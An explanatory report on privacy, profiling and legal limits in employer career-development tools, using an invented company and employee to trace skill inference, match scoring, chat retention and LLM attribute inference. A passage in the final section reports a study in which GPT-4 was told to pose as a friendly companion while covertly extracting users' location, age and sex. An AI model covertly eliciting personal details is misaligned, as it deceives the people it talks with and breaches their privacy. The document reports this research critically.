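# Profiling employees in employer-provided career-development tools: privacy risks, consent and legal limits

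## What these tools are and which laws govern them

A career-development tool is software that an employer provides to recommend training, mentors, projects or internal jobs to its staff, or to coach them about their careers. To tailor its recommendations, the software needs a profile of each person that covers what they can do, what they would like to do, and which suggestions they took up or ignored. Because the employer also sets salaries and decides on promotions, privacy law, AI regulation and labour law all apply to these tools, even though they may look like simple course catalogues.

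### Four common kinds of tool

A talent marketplace matches employees to jobs, projects and mentors inside the company. It works like a job site for a single employer. Managers post openings, staff state their interests, and the software ranks openings for each employee and employees for each opening.

A skills record lists what each employee can do, sometimes with a level for each skill. Employees can fill it in themselves, but software now does much of this work. A typical example is People Skills, a feature of Microsoft's office suite. According to Microsoft's *AI transparency in People Skills*, it generates a skill profile from each person's role and work activity. Employees can review their own profile, and leaders receive information about their staff's skills.

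A learning recommender suggests courses to employees, usually based on their job, recorded skills and earlier courses.

A chat-based career coach is a language model (software that generates text in reply to text) that employees can ask about their next step, an application or a stalled career. Marketplaces and course recommenders mostly collect clicks and form entries, but a coach collects whatever employees choose to write, which covers much more than courses.

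Vendors often build these functions on one store of data. Microsoft's *People Skills overview* lists several places where the same skills data appears, including the profile card that colleagues see, course suggestions in the company's learning product and a report for analysts. In a separate announcement, Microsoft adds a "Skills agent" and its general workplace chatbot, Copilot Chat. Microsoft says the analysts' report supports decisions on workforce planning and talent management. A report on skills across a whole organisation need not name anyone, but the data behind an employee's course suggestions also informs management's plans, and few employees would guess that from the suggestions.

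Vendors sell many of these tools under the loose label "talent intelligence". *How Talent Intelligence Is Redefining HR with Data*, an article from SHRM, the US professional body for personnel managers, cites a survey in which only 28% of companies clearly understood the technology. Josh Bersin, an industry analyst, told SHRM that it began in recruitment and that employers now use it for internal moves, skills development, leadership assessment and performance management. He said it can also help determine an individual's performance by comparing operational data with that of peers. Some products suggest courses, some rate people and some do both, so a buyer cannot tell from the label which kind a product is.

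These tools involve four parties. The employee enters data, uses the recommendations and is the subject of the profile. The manager posts openings and may see the skills or rankings of a team. The personnel department buys the tool and chooses its settings, and the vendor builds the software and usually hosts it. The settings can determine whether employees are profiled at all. According to Microsoft's *Privacy, sharing, and access controls in People Skills*, the customer's administrator chooses one of three settings Microsoft provides. AI can infer skills for all staff except those who opt out, only for those who opt in, or for nobody. The first option is the default.

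### An invented employer

The running example is an invented company, Tallenbach, which makes laboratory instruments. It has annual revenue of about €400 million and 2,000 employees, 1,500 in Germany and 500 in California. In 2026 it rents a career assistant from a software vendor. The assistant combines a skills record, job and course recommendations, and a chat window. A single personnel department in Germany runs it for both countries.

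Jutta Kern, a service engineer at the German site, asks the chat about jobs with less travel. She adds that she has been tired since her medical treatment in the spring and sometimes thinks about leaving. These are ordinary things to tell a career coach, but Tallenbach's systems now hold information about her health and a hint that she may resign, in a tool the company bought to fill vacancies and suggest training.

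### Personal data and profiling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The full wording is in *CHAPTER I*, a reprint of the law's opening articles by CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority. The data does not have to include a name. Kern's staff number next to a list of courses is personal data, and so is a spreadsheet with codes in place of names if someone at Tallenbach holds the key. The average number of courses per head at the German site is not personal data, because it describes no particular person.

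California's privacy law uses the term "personal information" for much the same thing. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, from the state's regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, expressly includes "inferences about the consumer's preferences and characteristics". An employee can be a "consumer" under this law.

Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Article 4 of the GDPR lists performance at work first among its examples, ahead of health, interests and reliability. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, a joint body of EU regulators since replaced by the European Data Protection Board, set out the standard reading in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Under this reading, profiling must be at least partly automated, use personal data, and aim to evaluate personal aspects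 of somebody.

Whether an analysis counts as profiling depends mostly on its aim. If Tallenbach counts its engineers by age to see how many will retire by 2035, it classifies people without judging any of them, and the Working Party does not consider this profiling. If the assistant predicts which engineers would make good team leaders, that is profiling. It remains profiling when a manager reads the prediction and makes her own decision, because the definition requires only some automation. The definition does not cover an opinion of Kern that a manager forms over lunch, because no automation is involved.

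California's definition, which the law firm Wilson Elser quotes in full, closely follows the European one but also names intelligence, ability, aptitude and predispositions. An employer would therefore find it hard to argue that an automated skill score is not profiling.

### What the employee supplies, what the system observes, what it infers

The Working Party also classified data by origin. Individuals provide some data directly, for example by answering a questionnaire. Organisations observe other data, such as the location an app records, and derive or infer the rest, such as a credit score.

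Kern's one message to the chat produces all of these. She supplied her request for less travel and told the chat about her tiredness, her treatment and her thought of leaving. The system observed that she wrote at 22:40 and then opened two part-time vacancies. It adds both facts to her interaction history, the record of what she typed, clicked, searched for and ignored. From this, the software could infer a lower appetite for promotion, a health problem, or a flight-risk score, which predicts how likely an employee is to resign. Whether it does so depends on how the vendor built it and which features Tallenbach switched on.

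Inferred data is the hardest for an employee to keep track of. Kern knows what she typed and could probably guess that the system logs her clicks, but she has no way to know about a score the system never shows her. The Working Party called derived and inferred data "new" personal data because the individual did not provide it, and noted that profiling is often invisible to the person being profiled.

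An inference can also be wrong and still be personal data. *People Skills AI inferencing*, from Microsoft, gives the example of somebody who writes a document on front-end development (the part of a website that visitors see) and may receive the skill tags "React" or "Angular". These are different programming toolkits, and many developers know only one. The software tags by closest match, so it may credit the writer with a skill they lack because they wrote about a related one. Microsoft refreshes the inferences about every 30 days, so an employee's record can change even in a month when they never open it.

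Regulators outside Europe take a similar view of where the boundary lies. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2023), a joint text by data protection authorities from around the world, covers AI used to manage staff performance and development as well as AI used in hiring. Under the resolution, a worker subject to an AI-assisted decision should be able to get information about inferred data and the resulting profiles, as well as the data the employer holds.

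### Controller and processor

The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. National Law Review's *Payroll administrator processor or controller under GDPR* reports, for example, that the European Data Protection Board assumes the employer decides whose data a payroll firm handles, how long the firm keeps it and which tax authorities receive it. The employer is therefore the controller and the payroll firm the processor.

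A processor doesn't have to look at the data, or even know that it is personal. Dimitrov, Petrov & Co.'s *The European Data Protection Board issued new guidelines* describes the Board's example of an employer that stores encrypted files with a hosting service. The service only stores the files, but storage is a form of processing, so the service is a processor and needs a contract with the employer that sets out its instructions.

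Tallenbach is the controller because it chose to have a career assistant and decided whose data goes in and what the results are for. Kern's manager and the personnel department act as part of the company and have no separate legal role. The vendor is a processor as long as it keeps to Tallenbach's instructions. If it used the chat logs to improve a product for its other customers, it would be deciding on a purpose of its own and would become a controller for that use.

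Large vendors tend to offer standard terms with little room for negotiation, but this does not shift responsibility away from the employer. The law firm Elvinger Hoss reported in *EDPB Guidelines 07/2020* that, in the Board's view, weaker bargaining power does not excuse a controller for accepting terms that breach the GDPR.

California has a comparable pair of roles, the "business" that determines why and how to process information and the "service provider" or "contractor" that works for it. The EU's AI Act instead calls developers of AI systems "providers" and users "deployers", according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Tallenbach is therefore a controller under the GDPR and a deployer under the AI Act, while its vendor is a processor under the GDPR and a provider under the AI Act. People who set up these tools often confuse the two sets of terms. The GDPR's terms depend on who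 makes decisions about the data, while the AI Act's depend on who built the system and who uses it.

### Which laws apply, to whom and from when

The table covers the four main laws. "ADMT" in the last row stands for automated decisionmaking technology, California's term for technology that uses personal information to replace, or substantially replace, human decisionmaking.

| Law | Whom it binds | Dates |
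|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controllers and processors with an establishment in the EU, plus some outside it that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there | Since 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR | The equivalent organisations for the UK | Separate UK text since 31 December 2020; most changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 since 5 February 2026; complaints procedures from 19 June 2026 |
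| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems | In force since 1 August 2024; first prohibitions since 2 February 2025; general application since 2 August 2026; high-risk systems in listed fields, including some uses in employment, from 2 December 2027 |
| California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) | For-profit businesses above certain thresholds that do business in California | Full cover for employees since 1 January 2023; risk assessments since 1 January 2026; ADMT rules from 1 January 2027 |

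Older guides get several of these dates wrong. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's date for high-risk systems, which had been 2 August 2026. It did not change the Act's general application date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). So the duty to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system, which matters for Tallenbach's chat window, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

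The UK dates come from the government's commencement plan, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, and the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Tallenbach has no British staff, so the UK rules would bind it only if it opened an office there.

A European employer can meet the CCPA's thresholds without noticing. A business is covered if its gross revenue in the preceding year was at least $26.625 million, if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of 100,000 or more Californian residents or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Several law firms' web pages, including Wilson Elser's, still give the older revenue figure of $25 million. The revenue need not come from California, according to the employment law firm Jackson Lewis, which cites the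 state's attorney general. Tallenbach is far above the threshold. The CCPA does not normally apply to nonprofits or public agencies, so a Californian university or city government using the same software would generally fall outside it.

The CCPA is the only one of more than 25 comprehensive state privacy laws that applies to workforce data, according to *California Privacy Agency Signals Heightened Focus on Workplace Privacy* (Argento, 2026). Its rules on employee data may still change, as the regulator invited comments on possible updates in spring 2026 (Lazzarotti, 2026).

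The laws also use different tests to decide whom they cover. The CCPA protects California residents, so a Californian engineer on a three-month posting to Germany keeps her rights under it, while Kern, who lives in Germany, has none. The GDPR's main test is whether the processing is part of the activities of an establishment in the EU, regardless of where the servers are or, on the wording of Article 3, where the employee lives. Since Tallenbach's German personnel department runs the assistant for all staff, the GDPR very probably covers the profiles of the 500 Californian staff as well, on top of California's own law. If the company had let its Californian office choose and run a separate tool, the GDPR might not have covered those profiles.

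## How a tool builds a profile from inputs, preferences and chats

A profile usually exists before the employee first opens the tool. The software imports personnel records, extracts skills from documents and messages, infers further skills, converts the result into numbers and ranks people by how well they fit jobs. Each later click, refusal and chat can change the profile, and the software sends parts of it to managers and personnel staff.

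Most public detail about how these tools build profiles comes from their vendors. Administrator manuals are fairly dependable because customers use them to configure the software, but they rarely cover how well a feature works. Brochures and roadmaps are less reliable because they tend to mix available features with ones the vendor hopes to build.

### Importing records and extracting skills

Gloat, which sells one of the older talent marketplaces, writes in its *Talent Marketplace buyer's guide* (2023) that a marketplace connected to a company's personnel, recruiting and training systems should be able to extract skills from education, work experience, courses and performance reviews. Managers write those reviews to judge someone's work, and the marketplace reuses them to suggest projects.

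Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, uses a narrower set of data for Career Hub, its career-development product. Workday extracts skills from the worker's job title, job description, work history and any skills the worker has listed. Employers can add data on vacancies and courses.

Oracle's *Data Used for AI-Based Career Suggestions* gives the most specific list, naming every field that Oracle's software compares. The fields include degrees, licences, languages and past jobs, as well as ambitions for the next three and five years, willingness to travel or relocate, interest in part-time work, and up to four places where the person does not want to work. The fields would cover Kern's wish for less travel but not her tiredness after medical treatment.

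Other products draw on employees' day-to-day work. TechWolf, which supplies skills data to other companies' personnel systems, can use CVs and performance reviews. It also lists as sources Jira and GitHub (where software teams track tasks and keep code), the sales system Salesforce, and the messaging services Teams and Slack. Microsoft's *Skill sources and AI transparency* tells employees that the AI in People Skills may use the subject lines of their emails, titles and summaries of their documents, transcripts of meetings they attend, and the job titles of the colleagues they deal with most. A change in a colleague's job title could therefore alter an employee's profile.

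Data can also flow to the vendor. To use Career Hub's matching features, an employer must contribute data from its own system for Workday's AI, according to Workday's *Setup Considerations* for that product. Workday automatically opts in customers on one of its standard contracts, and if an employer opts out for a feature, its staff lose access to that feature. Workday's shared skills library, Skills Cloud, draws on customers' contributed data as well as public and purchased data sets, though it takes in no customer's proprietary skills, according to Workday's *Setup Considerations* for the library. If Tallenbach's vendor works similarly, Tallenbach has to find out what the vendor does with the contributed data, because that determines whether the vendor is still only a processor.

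### Inferring skills nobody listed

A tool can extract the skills that a record mentions and infer others that it does not. Microsoft does both on its own recruitment site. A parser first copies education and work experience from a CV. The AI tool then infers skills from them, and applicants can see and edit the result.

When a worker edits her profile, Workday first suggests skills from her current job profile, then from completed projects, earlier job profiles and temporary internal teams. It uses machine learning to suggest more skills only after she has added all of these.

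Under People Skills' default settings, by contrast, colleagues can see inferred skills on an employee's profile card without any action on her part. Microsoft shows these skills in grey, then in blue with a tick once the employee confirms them. A colleague who does not know the colour code could easily mistake a grey skill for one the employee listed herself.

The model behind People Skills can infer only skills in the employer's skills library, and administrators can block it from inferring sensitive ones. It uses only activity from the past 90 days. If someone's job title is missing, the software infers one from their documents and the people they work with, then infers skills partly from that title. Microsoft warns that this could make the results less accurate. It also warns of weaker results for soft skills and for field workers, who spend less time in its software.

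Jutta Kern is a field worker who spends most days in customers' laboratories and writes few documents. A tool of this kind would therefore have little information about her, and anything she typed into a career chat could strongly affect her profile. Suppose she mentions in a later chat that she organised her team's rota for six weeks while the team leader was away, and Tallenbach's assistant infers that she has management skills.

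### Turning people and jobs into numbers

To compare a person with a job, software commonly represents each as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Workday describes the technique behind Skills Cloud only as "word representation machine learning". Such methods generally analyse a large amount of text and give similar vectors to terms that appear in similar contexts. "SQL" and "database queries" would therefore get similar vectors even though they share no words. Vectors often have hundreds of positions, and a single position usually has no meaning that a person could name.

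In a simple example, the three numbers in each vector stand for skill in SQL (a language for querying databases), analysis and management. Kern often looks up instrument faults in a database, so the tool gives her the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). A vacancy for a service planner, which involves little travel, has the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8).

A standard measure of fit is cosine similarity. The software multiplies the two vectors position by position, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. When no number is negative, the score runs from 0, for no skills in common, to 1, for the same skills in the same proportions.

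For Kern and the planner job, the sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48. Both vectors have length 1, so the similarity is 0.48.

The assistant then adds management at 0.6 because of her remark about the rota. Her vector becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0.6), and the sum rises to 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Her vector also lengthens to √1.36, or about 1.17, and dividing 0.96 by that length gives about 0.82.

The same remark affects her score for other jobs. The table adds a vacancy for a data analyst.

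| Vacancy | SQL, analysis, management | Similarity before the chat | Similarity after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service planner | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Data analyst | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Kern's score for the analyst job has fallen, although she is no worse at analysis than before. Cosine similarity compares the mix of skills and ignores the total amount, so an extra skill lowers her score for any job that does not call for it. If she wanted the analyst job, she has lost a clear lead because of a remark she probably thought harmless.

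Products add other rules to this kind of score. In Oracle's job profiles, each competency can have a weight, a minimum level and a marker that makes it a requirement. Workday can use job levels to keep suggestions at a suitable seniority, and employers can restrict suggestions to jobs in the worker's country. If Tallenbach's tool had that last setting on, it would never suggest a German vacancy to an engineer in California, however well she matched.

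The same scores rank employees for each opening, and Gloat says its recommendations to project leaders include "passive talent", meaning people who have not applied. Kern's new score of 0.82 could therefore lead the tool to recommend her to a manager she has never contacted.

### How clicks, refusals and ambitions change the profile

Once the tool is running, the employee's reactions become data. According to TechWolf's *How It Works*, when an employee responds to a list of suggested skills, the system records which skills she approved or rejected, when, and who made the choice. It then recalculates its scores, and a rejection can also change its confidence in related skills. In the example above, if Kern rejected "management", the planner job's score would drop back to 0.48, and the tool might also lower its confidence in a related skill such as scheduling. The tool would still keep a record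 of her rejection.

Tools use stated ambitions in a similar way. Workday advises employers to encourage each worker to list 10 to 20 skills and 5 to 10 skills that interest them. Workers can also choose a career focus. According to Workday's *FAQ* on Career Hub, those who choose to grow in their current role get suggested interests related to that job, while those open to moving also get suggestions related to other jobs they have picked.

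Employees may misjudge who can see these choices. Managers can view a worker's saved career path if she shares it with them. According to Workday, administrators have a separate report on the paths that workers have saved. A worker's saved plan to leave her department may therefore not be private, even if she tells nobody about it.

A tool can also use other people's behaviour. One part of Workday's learning software recommends courses partly from what workers in similar roles have completed, so Kern's suggestions could change because other service engineers took a course. Workday also suggests jobs to outside applicants based on the vacancies they have viewed or applied for. A tool that used the same method for staff would treat the two part-time vacancies Kern opened late at night as a preference for part-time work, though she never stated one.

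By 2026, some vendors were trying to remove the need for employees to update their profiles. Heather Yurko, a vice president at Gloat, told SHRM in August 2026 that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without waiting for each instruction) now work continuously across recruiting, personnel and training systems, shared files and transcripts of Zoom calls, with "no more logging in or updating information." This saves employees time, but logging in also let them see and correct their profiles. Yurko recommends explaining to employees and managers why an agent makes a recommendation, which would partly replace that check.

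### Chat logs and assistant memory

Microsoft gives more detail than most vendors about what its workplace assistant, Copilot, stores. A single conversation can leave a copy of the text, an entry in an audit log and a "memory" that shapes later answers. Tallenbach's rented assistant may work differently, but the company can ask its vendor which of these records the assistant keeps.

Copies of the questions and answers go into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. According to Microsoft, compliance administrators can search the folder with eDiscovery, a tool for gathering evidence in lawsuits and internal investigations. A line manager without that role would have to ask someone who has it to run the search.

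These searches can easily pick up more than the investigator wanted. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains that Copilot chats are stored in the same mailbox as emails and turn up in broad searches unless the investigator filters them out. An optional setting also adds the rest of a conversation from the 12 hours before and after each hit. If a company used Copilot as its career coach, a search about a customer's complaint could bring up an engineer's questions about part-time work.

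Deleting a chat does not remove it immediately. In Microsoft's example, a company keeps chats for 30 days and an employee deletes a message after 10. The message disappears from her screen, but investigators can still find it until the 30 days are over and the system has finished its clean-up, which usually takes up to another week or so. Even when the policy is to delete chats after one day, the process can take 16 days. A legal hold, which preserves data for a lawsuit or investigation, suspends deletion. If an employee leaves and the company deletes her account, chats under a retention policy stay searchable in an inactive mailbox.

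According to Microsoft, the audit log records who used Copilot, when and where, and which files Copilot opened to produce an answer. It does not contain the text of the conversation. Microsoft keeps these entries for 180 days by default, but the period depends on the customer's licence and settings.

Memory is the hardest of these records for an employer to control. Copilot can save facts about a user and infer details from past chats to tailor later answers. The feature is on by default. Microsoft states that administrators can search and delete both kinds of memory but cannot restrict what kind of information Copilot remembers or set a retention period for it. The audit log does not record memory actions.

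Inferred details disappear within seven days after the user deletes every chat that mentioned them, but a saved memory stays until someone deletes it separately. If an assistant built like Copilot had saved the fact that Kern wants less travel because of her treatment, that fact would remain after she deleted the conversation. A "temporary" chat would not have helped her either, because Microsoft makes temporary chats available to investigators in the same way as normal ones.

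Another Copilot feature draws memories from messages and emails. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, from the IT firm itelio, users can delete such a memory only by deleting the message or email it came from. An employee who needs the email for her work would have to keep the memory too, or ask her employer to switch the feature off.

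### What managers and personnel staff receive

In People Skills, personnel analysts see totals for groups of staff, while managers and leaders can also see the skills of individual team members, including those the AI inferred. Microsoft says it did not design the product for behavioural monitoring, performance management or employment decisions, but a manager who has seen a list of someone's skills may still have it in mind when she chooses whom to promote. Microsoft also keeps the historical data in its analytics product after the link to that product is switched off.

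Workday separates the employee's view from the manager's more clearly. It says managers do not gain access to their team's information in Career Hub. Elsewhere in Workday's system, however, an employer can let some users see the skill levels that the software estimates for other workers. Workday explains that the employer can also add skills data to talent reviews and to the tables managers use when reviewing pay. The skill that prompts a course suggestion can therefore also appear in a pay review if the employer sets the system up that way.

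A flight-risk score usually goes to managers or personnel staff, and the employee may never learn of it. SHRM lists the typical inputs as engagement at work, time since the last promotion, absences, changes in performance ratings, and sometimes the length of the commute or activity on LinkedIn. The model finds patterns among people who resigned and scores current staff by how closely they fit those patterns. An employee can receive a high score without having said anything about leaving.

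Vendors describe these predictions at different levels of detail. Workday's *Employee Retention* offers forecasts for groups of employees, using their survey feedback. Workday's *Meet Talent Management Agent* (2026) comes closer to describing predictions about individuals. Its sample screen shows only average engagement scores for teams, but in the accompanying story a manager learns of a retention risk early enough to have "the retention talk", which would require knowing which employee to talk to. The agent also drafts performance reviews. Gloat's Yurko told SHRM that agents can reveal a retention risk months before an exit interview.

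Eightfold, another large vendor, goes furthest in combining these functions. *What's next in AI for HR*, by its product chief Sachit Kamat, describes a "digital twin", a profile of each employee's knowledge, skills and tasks that the software compiles from everyday work. The company proposes to use it for career suggestions, status updates and draft performance reviews. Kamat presents all this as "coming soon" but ends by calling the technology live, so a buyer would need a demonstration to know which parts exist.

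Managers do not always know what to do with predictions about which employees might leave. In UNLEASH (2026), the analyst Michael Rochelle describes a "list trap", in which models produce a growing list of these employees but managers get little context or guidance.

Kern told the career assistant that she sometimes thinks about leaving. A system that can analyse transcripts of Zoom calls could also analyse coaching chats, so Tallenbach should get the vendor to say in writing whether chat text is used in any score, and who receives that score.

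### A data map to copy

A data map lists the items a tool holds and where each one goes. It works best with one row per item, because one product can hold a job title, a chat and a prediction under different rules. The "who sees it" column should include administrators and investigators as well as managers. If data moves to a second system, such as an analytics report, the copy needs its own row, because deleting the original may not delete the copy.

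The map below is Tallenbach's first draft for Kern. Its settings and periods are invented, although several follow the Microsoft and Workday features above. The periods are not legal recommendations. Tallenbach has left the gaps visible because each one is a question for the vendor or a decision for the company.

| Item | Source | Supplied, observed or inferred | Who sees it | How long it is kept |
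|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job title, work history, location | Personnel system | Supplied by Kern and Tallenbach | Kern, her manager, personnel staff | As long as the personnel record |
| Performance ratings | Personnel system | Supplied by her manager | Kern, her manager, personnel staff | Personnel system: 3 years; copy in the tool: not yet known |
| CV and listed skills | Kern | Supplied | Kern, colleagues, managers with vacancies | Until Kern changes them or leaves |
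| Ambitions, travel and location preferences | Kern's career form | Supplied | Kern, administrators; her manager if she shares them | Until Kern changes them or leaves |
| Skills from documents and meetings | Workplace files and transcripts | Inferred | Kern, colleagues, managers | Recalculated every 30 days |
| Skills from coaching chats | Career chat | Inferred | Kern, managers with vacancies | Not yet decided |
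| Match score for each vacancy | Skills, preferences and job data | Inferred | Kern, managers with vacancies | Recalculated every working day |
| Clicks, searches, accepted and rejected suggestions | Use of the tool | Observed | Administrators, vendor's support staff | 12 months |
| Text of chats | Career chat | Supplied by Kern; answers generated by the assistant | Kern, compliance staff through a search | 30 days, plus up to about a week for deletion |
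| Audit entry for each chat | Use of the tool | Observed | Security and compliance staff | 180 days |
| Assistant's memory of Kern | Career chat | Supplied or inferred | Kern, compliance staff through a search | Until someone deletes it; no automatic limit |
| Flight-risk score | Absences, ratings, time since promotion; possibly chats | Inferred | Personnel staff, if Tallenbach switches it on | Not yet decided |

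## What a profile can reveal and how it can harm

Tallenbach's data map lists what the assistant stores about Jutta Kern, but not what somebody could work out from it. A language model that reads her chats can guess her age, family situation or health. Tallenbach may then learn something she chose to keep private, or she may miss out on a job because of a wrong guess she has never seen.

Researchers have seldom tested career-development tools directly. Most of the evidence comes from studies of social media posts, general chatbots, hiring software and staff-monitoring software, and some of it applies to career assistants better than the rest.

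### Private facts in ordinary text

In the best-known experiment, Staab, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich (*Beyond Memorization*, 2023) sampled 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. They read the comments and noted what they could tell about each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Then they gave the comments to nine language models, asked each for its three best guesses, and counted how often the guesses matched their own notes.

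GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, matched the notes with its first guess in 85.5% of cases and with one of its three guesses in 95.2%. Its first guess was right for 98% of the labels for sex, 93% for place of birth and 86% for location. It did worst on income, at 62.5%, though there were only 40 cases. Small clues were often enough. In the paper's example, a commenter complains about getting stuck at a junction while waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Kern could leave a similar clue by asking for a job that starts after the nursery opens.

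The 85.5% figure covers only the attributes that the researchers could label with reasonable certainty themselves. They had 1,066 labels for 520 people, or about two of the eight attributes per person. GPT-4 therefore came close to careful human readers on the attributes those readers could infer, but the figure does not measure its accuracy on the rest. The labels are also the readers' judgements, so a mistake that the readers and the model shared would count as a correct answer.

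The biggest change is that profiling has become much faster and cheaper. Labelling the profiles took the researchers about 112 hours, and they estimate that a model does it 240 times faster and 100 times more cheaply. Personnel departments have never had enough staff to search everyone's messages for hints about their private lives, but software can now do it overnight.

Removing names and places gives only limited protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that replaced locations, dates, organisations, ages and amounts of money with asterisks. GPT-4 still got 55% of the locations right, down from 86%. The anonymiser roughly halved the model's accuracy on facts the text had stated openly, but accuracy fell only from 69% to 62% on facts that readers had needed to infer.

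A later study, *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), had better evidence of the truth than earlier work because its 208 Reddit users had stated their own age and sex on their profiles. The researchers removed comments that directly revealed either, which left 93,591 comments. Their system, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, got sex right for 88.5% of the users and age right for 81%, counting an age range as correct if it included the true age.

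The system also traced each guess back to the comments behind it, typically about 3% of a person's total. A model given only those comments succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of comments picked at random. In principle, Kern could protect herself by deleting a handful of messages, but she would need to know which ones.

Chat histories are more like conversations with a career coach than forum posts are. In February 2026, researchers at Rutgers University collected complete ChatGPT histories from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and surveyed them about themselves. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports that 34.5% of 1.24 million messages contained personal information. A quarter of those messages concerned jobs and education, 12% concerned mood, personality or state of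 mind, and 4% concerned physical health. The users wrote them to a general chatbot that had not asked about their careers.

Zaman and Garimella then deleted every message in which a user described their own age, sex, religion or similar traits, and asked a freely available model to guess country, gender and age group from the rest. They measured the results with F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a group's members the model identifies with the share of its guesses for that group that are correct. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common group. For country and gender, the first 5% of a person's history was typically enough. The model dates from 2024, and the researchers note that stronger commercial models might recover more.

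In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single chat about mental health. An ordinary career conversation would normally reveal less, but health can easily come up, as it did in Kern's message about her treatment.

A chatbot can also draw information out of users. Staab and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to act as a friendly companion while secretly finding out the user's location, age and sex. A second copy of GPT-4 played the users and was instructed not to reveal these details. Over 224 conversations, the companion's first guess was right 59% of the time. Because both sides were simulated, the result is weak evidence of how real people would behave. A career-coaching chatbot has good reason to ask about plans, family commitments and frustrations,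 even without secret instructions. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites research suggesting that people disclose more than they intend to chatbots that seem human or argue persuasively.

### Guesses about personality

Models are much worse at judging personality than at guessing age or sex. Researchers usually correlate a model's estimates with people's own questionnaire answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier studies with correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. A correlation of 0.3 means the estimates account for 9% (0.3 squared) of the differences between people. The paper also notes that the confidence a model expressed was a poor guide to its accuracy.

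How a chatbot is used also affects how well it judges personality. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 600 Americans filled in a questionnaire and chatted with GPT-4. When the chatbot openly assessed their personality, its ratings correlated with their questionnaire scores at up to about 0.45, which accounts for only a fifth of the variation between people. It did worst when it acted as an ordinary assistant, as a career-coaching chatbot does most of the time. If Tallenbach's vendor offered to label staff "introverted" or "resilient" based on their chats, the labels would be mostly guesswork.

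### When the profile is wrong

Some errors occur when models fill gaps in the information they have about a person. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) invented 150 people and gave twelve models three facts about each. The models then did tasks such as choosing a birthday present, writing a letter of recommendation or describing the person's flat. Another model classified every claim as restating a fact, extending it by one step of common sense, relying on a stereotype about a group, or having no basis at all. The researchers counted the last two as over-inference. A human checker who had not seen the classifications reviewed a sample of 400 claims and agreed with the model on whether a claim was over-inference in 95% of cases.

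All twelve models over-inferred, in 35% to 49% of their claims. The rate was 38.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 35.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The test pushes models towards invention, since nobody can describe a stranger's flat from three facts, and the average fell to 27% on the most concrete tasks. An unsupported claim can also be true. Even so, writing a letter of recommendation is close to what a career tool does, and a manager who reads one can't tell which parts were invented.

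Asking a model to check itself is a weak safeguard. When the models audited their own answers, those with the lowest self-reported rates of over-inference tended to have the highest actual rates. The smallest model from the Chinese company Alibaba had a self-reported rate of 13% and an actual rate of 49%. With only twelve models, the pattern is uncertain, but it is a reason for Tallenbach to ask the vendor for an outside test.

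Errors can also pile up in an assistant's memory. In a small trial with two invented people, nine of the twelve models added guesses at a steady rate over eight rounds of conversation. The five that added guesses fastest almost never removed one. Sun and colleagues had told the models to preserve what they had stored, so the trial shows what can happen under that instruction but not how common it is.

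Other errors fall on particular groups. In the ChatGPT histories, Zaman and Garimella's model classified 165 of 360 women as men and did not identify the correct age group for any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Its written reasons show that it made these errors by treating technical topics as a sign of a man and up-to-date interests as a sign of youth. It would probably classify Kern, an engineer who asks about databases, as a man for the same reason.

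Leaving sex and age out of the profile does not solve this. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, gave three models sets of 100 posts from the social network X and asked them to recommend ten from each set. The writers had reported their own characteristics in a survey. From the text alone, the models over-represented writers aged 65 and above by 3.5 percentage points and under-represented Black writers by 1.6 to 2.7 points. The models preferred longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, which some groups write more often. Telling the models who the writers were changed little. The gaps are modest and the setting is social media, but a talent marketplace that ranks staff on free text could favour a style of writing in the same way.

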